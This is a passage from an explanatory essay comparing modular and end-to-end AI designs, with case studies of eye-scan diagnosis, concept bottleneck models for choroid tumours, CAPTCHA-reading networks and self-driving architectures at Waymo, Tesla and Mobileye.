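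Decomposition made the system's failure on a new device easier to notice and repair, but did not prevent it. The five copies of the first network produced very different tissue maps of the same scan, which a hospital could take as a sign that something was wrong. The repair took 152 scans, about a hundredth of the 14,884 originally used to train the second network.

That ratio assumes the alternative is to collect a complete new training set, which few developers would do. A more realistic baseline is to continue training the end-to-end network on a few hundred scans from the new device. De Fauw and colleagues' main results do not include this test, so the actual reduction in scans is unknown. The two-stage system may also be quicker to adapt, even if both designs need similar numbers of scans, because its labels are available sooner. A specialist can outline the tissues on the day of the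 scan, whereas the team established correct referrals from patients' later records.

The tissue map also limits what the second network can use. Because the map has one label per point, it cannot record details such as the degree of inflammation. De Fauw's team suggests adding layers of information for diseases where such details matter. Concept bottleneck models have the same problem when their list of concepts is incomplete.

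### Named findings in rare tumours

Moorfields could supply thousands of scans because the diseases are common. Uveal melanoma, a cancer of the eye, affects about 5.1 people per million in the United States. *A Concept-based Interpretable Model for the Diagnosis of Choroid Neoplasias* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses images of 750 patients with tumours of the choroid, the layer behind the retina. A Beijing hospital took 18 years to collect them. Of the patients, 542 had melanomas, 128 had benign haemangiomas and 80 had cancers that had spread from elsewhere in the body.

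Wu's team built a concept bottleneck model whose concepts are findings from existing medical reports on 97 patients. GPT-4 extracted phrases such as "late-stage staining", and two senior eye doctors corrected them to produce a final list of 103 findings. For each finding, a linear classifier learned to distinguish images with it from images without it. Another linear classifier turned the 103 scores into a diagnosis.

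With all three types of image available, the concept model had an F1 score of 91.0% and an end-to-end network had 89.2%. The uncertainty ranges overlap, and the test set contained at most about 97 patients, perhaps ten of whom had the rarest tumour. Using concepts therefore did not measurably reduce accuracy, and it required little labelling because the reports already existed. But both models used images from the same patients, and Wu and colleagues did not test how accuracy changes with fewer patients. The concept model also started from the image features of an already trained network, apparently the end-to-end one. If so, it needed all of that network's data too.

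Wu's team also tried image features from models pretrained on pictures and text:

| Source of image features | Pretraining | F1 score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues' own network | Included the eye images | 91.0 |
| BioMedCLIP | 15 million captioned figures from medical papers | 57.2 |
| MedCLIP | Chest x-rays | 52.5 |
| CLIP | General images and captions | 28.8 |

Training on the right kind of image explains most of the gap, since the team's end-to-end network reached 89.2% without any named findings. The team instead attributes the gap to the experts' knowledge of the relevant findings. The table shows that these pretrained models were poor substitutes for eye images in 2024, but not how a medical foundation model (a large model pretrained for many medical tasks) would do after further training on the same 750 patients.

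Later work has not settled that comparison. *Assessing the Clinical Utility of Multimodal Large Language Models*, from October 2025, tested general models on pigmented lesions of the choroid. The models first had to list possible diagnoses, then choose between two, and finally received clinical information. The sample was small, and the study did not include a concept model trained on the same patients. *Deep learning for early diagnosis of uveal melanoma*, a 2026 meta-analysis, found that deep networks rarely mistook harmless lesions for melanoma, but that the share of melanomas they detected varied widely between studies.

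The meta-analysis also points to a problem with the diagnoses used as correct answers. Doctors seldom biopsy the choroid because this can spread tumour cells, so most diagnoses come from specialists who look at the images. A model that uses the specialists' list of findings may agree with their diagnoses more often than with a biopsy. The studies in the meta-analysis also lacked tests on outside data, and Wu's patients all came from one hospital. The 46.6% error rate on De Fauw's second scanner shows how misleading a test at one site can be.

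Named findings may be more useful to the people who read them. When six junior doctors could consult the model's findings, their accuracy rose from 51.9% to 65.5%, while two senior doctors stayed at 91.4%. The 42% improvement that Wu and colleagues report is the relative rise in the juniors' F1 score, from 38.5% to 54.7%. Some of the improvement may come from seeing the cases a second time. The juniors also remained far from reliable. If the test patients had the same mix of tumours as the whole collection, a doctor who always answered "melanoma" would have been right about 72% of the time.

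### Concepts with fewer labels

Few hospitals have reports as detailed as those in Beijing. *A two-step concept-based approach for enhanced interpretability and trust*, a 2025 study of skin lesions, lists the need for detailed annotations as a main obstacle to concept bottleneck models. Two recent methods replace some of these annotations with medical knowledge about how often each finding occurs in each disease.

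*Less Annotation, More Interpretation* (2026) applies this to cancer imaging. For patients with concept labels, training uses the usual concept loss. For the others, it compares the distribution of predicted findings within each diagnosis with the distribution expected from medical knowledge. The final classifier's starting weights also come from this knowledge. *Weakly Supervised Concept Learning with Class-Level Priors for Interpretable Medical Diagnosis* (2025) uses no individual concept labels.

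Frequencies are weaker evidence than labels. Suppose that 80% of melanomas show a certain finding. Training penalizes a network that reports the finding in only half of all melanomas, but it may not penalize one that reports it in the wrong 80%. A network could therefore still learn the reasoning shortcuts that Marconato and colleagues described. The 2025 paper also warns that the frequencies may be less reliable for rare diseases, which have the fewest labelled patients.

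### Letters made of contours and surfaces

The largest claimed reduction in data comes from reading CAPTCHAs, the distorted strings of letters that websites once used to keep out bots. In 2017, Dileep George and colleagues at Vicarious published the Recursive Cortical Network (RCN), a model with a structure based on the brain's visual system. The model represents how a letter could produce an image, then works backwards from a given image to identify the letter.

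George, Lázaro-Gredilla and Guntupalli (2020), in *From CAPTCHA to Commonsense*, explain its main parts:

- **Contours.** Short edges form longer pieces of outline, and these form a letter. Each piece may shift a little, so the model tolerates distortion.
- **Lateral connections.** When one piece of outline shifts, its neighbours have to shift with it. Otherwise a heap of disconnected strokes could pass for a letter.
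- **Surfaces.** A separate model fills in colour and texture. Neighbouring patches tend to look alike unless a contour runs between them. A striped A and a plain A therefore have the same contours.

To read a string, the network passes messages up from the edges to the letters and back down. This lets it revise a local guess that does not fit the whole. For example, the strokes of "un" can look like an "m" when the letters touch. The "m" fits some of the strokes well, but "un" accounts for all of them, so "m" becomes less likely. No theorem guarantees that this procedure finds even an approximately correct answer in a network with loops like RCN's, so the evidence that it works is experimental.

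According to Vicarious' *Common Sense, Cortex, and CAPTCHA* (2017), one model solved 66.6% of reCAPTCHAs, 64.4% of BotDetect's puzzles, 57.4% of Yahoo's and 57.1% of PayPal's. A type of CAPTCHA counts as ineffective once a program can solve 1% of its puzzles. Tuning the model to one style raised its accuracy to up to 90%. Axios' *Computers are learning to recognize letters like we do* (2017) adds that the model had five training examples per character and that people solve 87.4% of reCAPTCHAs. If a puzzle has seven letters and the errors are independent, solving 66.6% of whole strings corresponds to reading about 94% of letters correctly.

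### How large was the saving?

According to the summary of the original article in *Recursive Cortical Networks* (2017), a convolutional network needed a training set 50,000 times as large as the recursive cortical network's. As a rough check, five examples of each of 26 letters make 130 pictures, and 50,000 times that is 6.5 million. This is consistent with the millions of labelled examples that, according to the same summary, an earlier deep network had needed for one style of CAPTCHA.

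However, the deep networks were also more accurate, as Axios reports. The last few points of accuracy often take the most data, so the factor of 50,000 probably exaggerates the saving. A fairer comparison would use a convolutional network trained on just enough data to solve 66.6% of the puzzles. The test on text in ordinary photographs comes closer to this. RCN used 300 times less training data than the best deep networks of the time and was still more accurate, so this smaller factor is better supported.

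RCN also coped better with unfamiliar spacing. When George's team moved the letters slightly further apart, the convolutional network's accuracy dropped and RCN's did not. RCN can handle the change because it has lateral connections and models each letter separately, and a letter keeps its shape wherever it stands. Its designers had to build in that knowledge by hand, and a count of training images does not include that work.

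End-to-end methods soon needed few real examples too. The network in *An End-to-End Attack on Text-based CAPTCHAs Based on Cycle-Consistent Generative Adversarial Network* (2020) learned first from artificial puzzles and then from at most 500 labelled real ones. Later, general multimodal models could read many text puzzles without any training for the task. In a test reported in *IllusionCAPTCHA* (2025), GPT-4o read 76.7% of the simplest text puzzles, 66.7% of those with overlapping letters, and only 36.7% of those that combined overlap with visual noise. These scores are all multiples of one thirtieth, so each probably comes from about 30 images.

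Later in 2025, *MCA-Bench* measured accuracies above 96% for vision-language models on simple tasks, but as low as 2.5% on tasks with physical interaction or several steps of reasoning. In *COGNITION*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) likewise found that current models reliably solve puzzles that mainly require recognition, at about the cost and speed of a person. Precise localisation and spatial reasoning were much harder for the models.

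George and colleagues predicted in 2020 that models like RCN would do better in the long run because they learn from less data and generalise better. But so far, general models have done better at reading text. They now need no new examples to read an unfamiliar style of lettering, although they have learned from far more images and text in total than RCN.

### Where driving systems are divided

A driving system has to work out what is around the car (perception) and decide where to go (planning). Developers disagree about how far to separate these tasks, and part of the argument goes back to Mobileye's 2016 case for modules. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2023) extended that case in *Are we on the edge of a “ChatGPT moment” for autonomous driving?*, arguing that end-to-end learning is neither sufficient nor necessary for self-driving. They wrote that regulators should be able to see and influence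 how a car trades speed against safety. Engineers should also be able to fix one mistake without causing others, which is difficult when everything is in one network.

Mobileye still follows this plan. Its *Compound AI* (2025) describes separate components for sensing, planning and acting, each with one or more models of its own. In an investor presentation, Mobileye justifies the division by the trade-off between bias and variance. Bias is error from a model being too rigid to describe reality, and variance is error from a model fitting its particular training data too closely. Fixed abstractions such as "sense, plan, act" reduce variance but may add bias. By this argument, the division saves data only if the components leave out little that matters for driving.

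GM's *Compound AI* (2026) also proposes a structured middle path between separate modules and pure end-to-end learning. NVIDIA puts two complete systems side by side, a perception and planning system with a safety certificate and an end-to-end system for complicated situations.

Tesla is the best-known developer of an end-to-end design. Its head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, gave a technical account of it in an October 2025 talk, recorded as *A Peek into Tesla’s Autonomous Future* (2025). Teslarati reports that Elluswamy argued programmers can hardly write rules for details such as whether an animal beside the road means to cross. Tesla's fleet generates the equivalent of 500 years of driving every day, so the company has less need than most to learn from few examples. It has also built tools for inspecting the network, including one that reconstructs the scene in three dimensions. Axios' *Waymo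 says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) lists Wayve and Waabi as other developers of end-to-end systems.

### One network with named outputs

Waymo trains its model end to end but also makes it produce components that a person can name. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes three parts:

1. A sensor encoder combines camera, lidar and radar data over time and outputs objects and their attributes. Lidar measures distances with laser light.
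2. A vision-language model, trained with Google's Gemini, interprets unusual scenes. If a vehicle is on fire ahead, for example, it can suggest another route even though the lane is clear.
3. A decoder uses both outputs to predict what other road users will do, draw a map of the road and plan the car's path.

During training, errors in the final output adjust all three parts together. A separate validation layer then checks each planned path against physical limits and traffic laws, according to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026).

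The parts also exchange embeddings, which are long lists of unnamed numbers. The planned path can therefore depend on information missing from the named objects, much as in a concept bottleneck model with a direct connection to the image. The named outputs are still useful for checking the path and running simulations efficiently.

Waymo's history also counts against dividing perception very finely. The company began with many specialised models, such as one for pedestrians and another for traffic lights, and replaced them with a few large ones. It now calls the earlier design "modular spaghetti" and says that data, not "brittle human priors", should determine what is relevant. It has kept named components mainly to check a large network, and this is closer to how KEMLP uses rules than to the Surrey sign reader.

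### Comparisons on the same data

In these accounts, none of the companies says how much data its design saves. Srikanth Thirumalai, a vice president at Waymo, told Axios that pure end-to-end systems did not meet the company's safety standard at its scale. Waymo presumably tested this on its own data, but these accounts do not include the results. Waymo also has a commercial interest in the conclusion, since a high standard of proof favours the company with the longest record.

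Academic comparisons are narrower. The survey by Manas and colleagues describes HKTSG, a system that first turns a traffic scene into graphs of the vehicles, the pedestrians and their relations. On one dataset, it was 14.7% more accurate than a standard video network but only 2–3% more accurate than another recent method, so the larger gain is partly due to a weak baseline. This result and the gain that Stoian's team got from logical requirements with few labels both concern scene understanding. Neither shows how many fewer miles of driving data a modular system needs to drive equally well.

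### Why crash records cannot settle it

Crash records measure driving itself. Over more than 170 million driverless miles up to December 2025, Waymo's cars had 92% fewer crashes with serious injuries than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities, according to a presentation by the company. But that figure compares a complete system with people, so it doesn't show which part of the system is responsible for the difference.

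A comparison between companies does not isolate the architecture either. Waymo uses cameras, lidar, radar and detailed maps, while Tesla relies on cameras. If each difference multiplies the crash rate by some factor, the ratio of two companies' crash rates *r₁* and *r₂* satisfies

ln(*r₁*/*r₂*) = *architecture* + *sensors* + *maps* + *roads and weather* + *everything else*.

The records supply only the total on the left. We cannot use them to separate the terms on the right, because the companies differ in every term at once. Miles with a supervising driver add another difference, since the driver may prevent crashes that the software would have caused.

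Sources even classify the designs differently. Mobileye lists Waymo as a compound system like its own, in contrast to Tesla. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* emphasises that Waymo trains its model end to end, as Tesla and Wayve do. Both descriptions are accurate, because Waymo's model has named outputs and a separate check as well as end-to-end training. Waymo's software also changed over the years its record covers, so its miles were not all driven with one architecture.

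A conclusive test would put two designs in identical cars, with the same sensors, maps and training data, and assign them to the same roads at random. If one design crashed half as often as the other, the test would need about 75 crashes in total for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. A safe fleet would have to drive an enormous distance to have that many serious crashes. Developers could learn something sooner by giving both designs the same recorded scenes and comparing the paths they plan. NVIDIA's paired systems would suit such a test because both already run in the same car.
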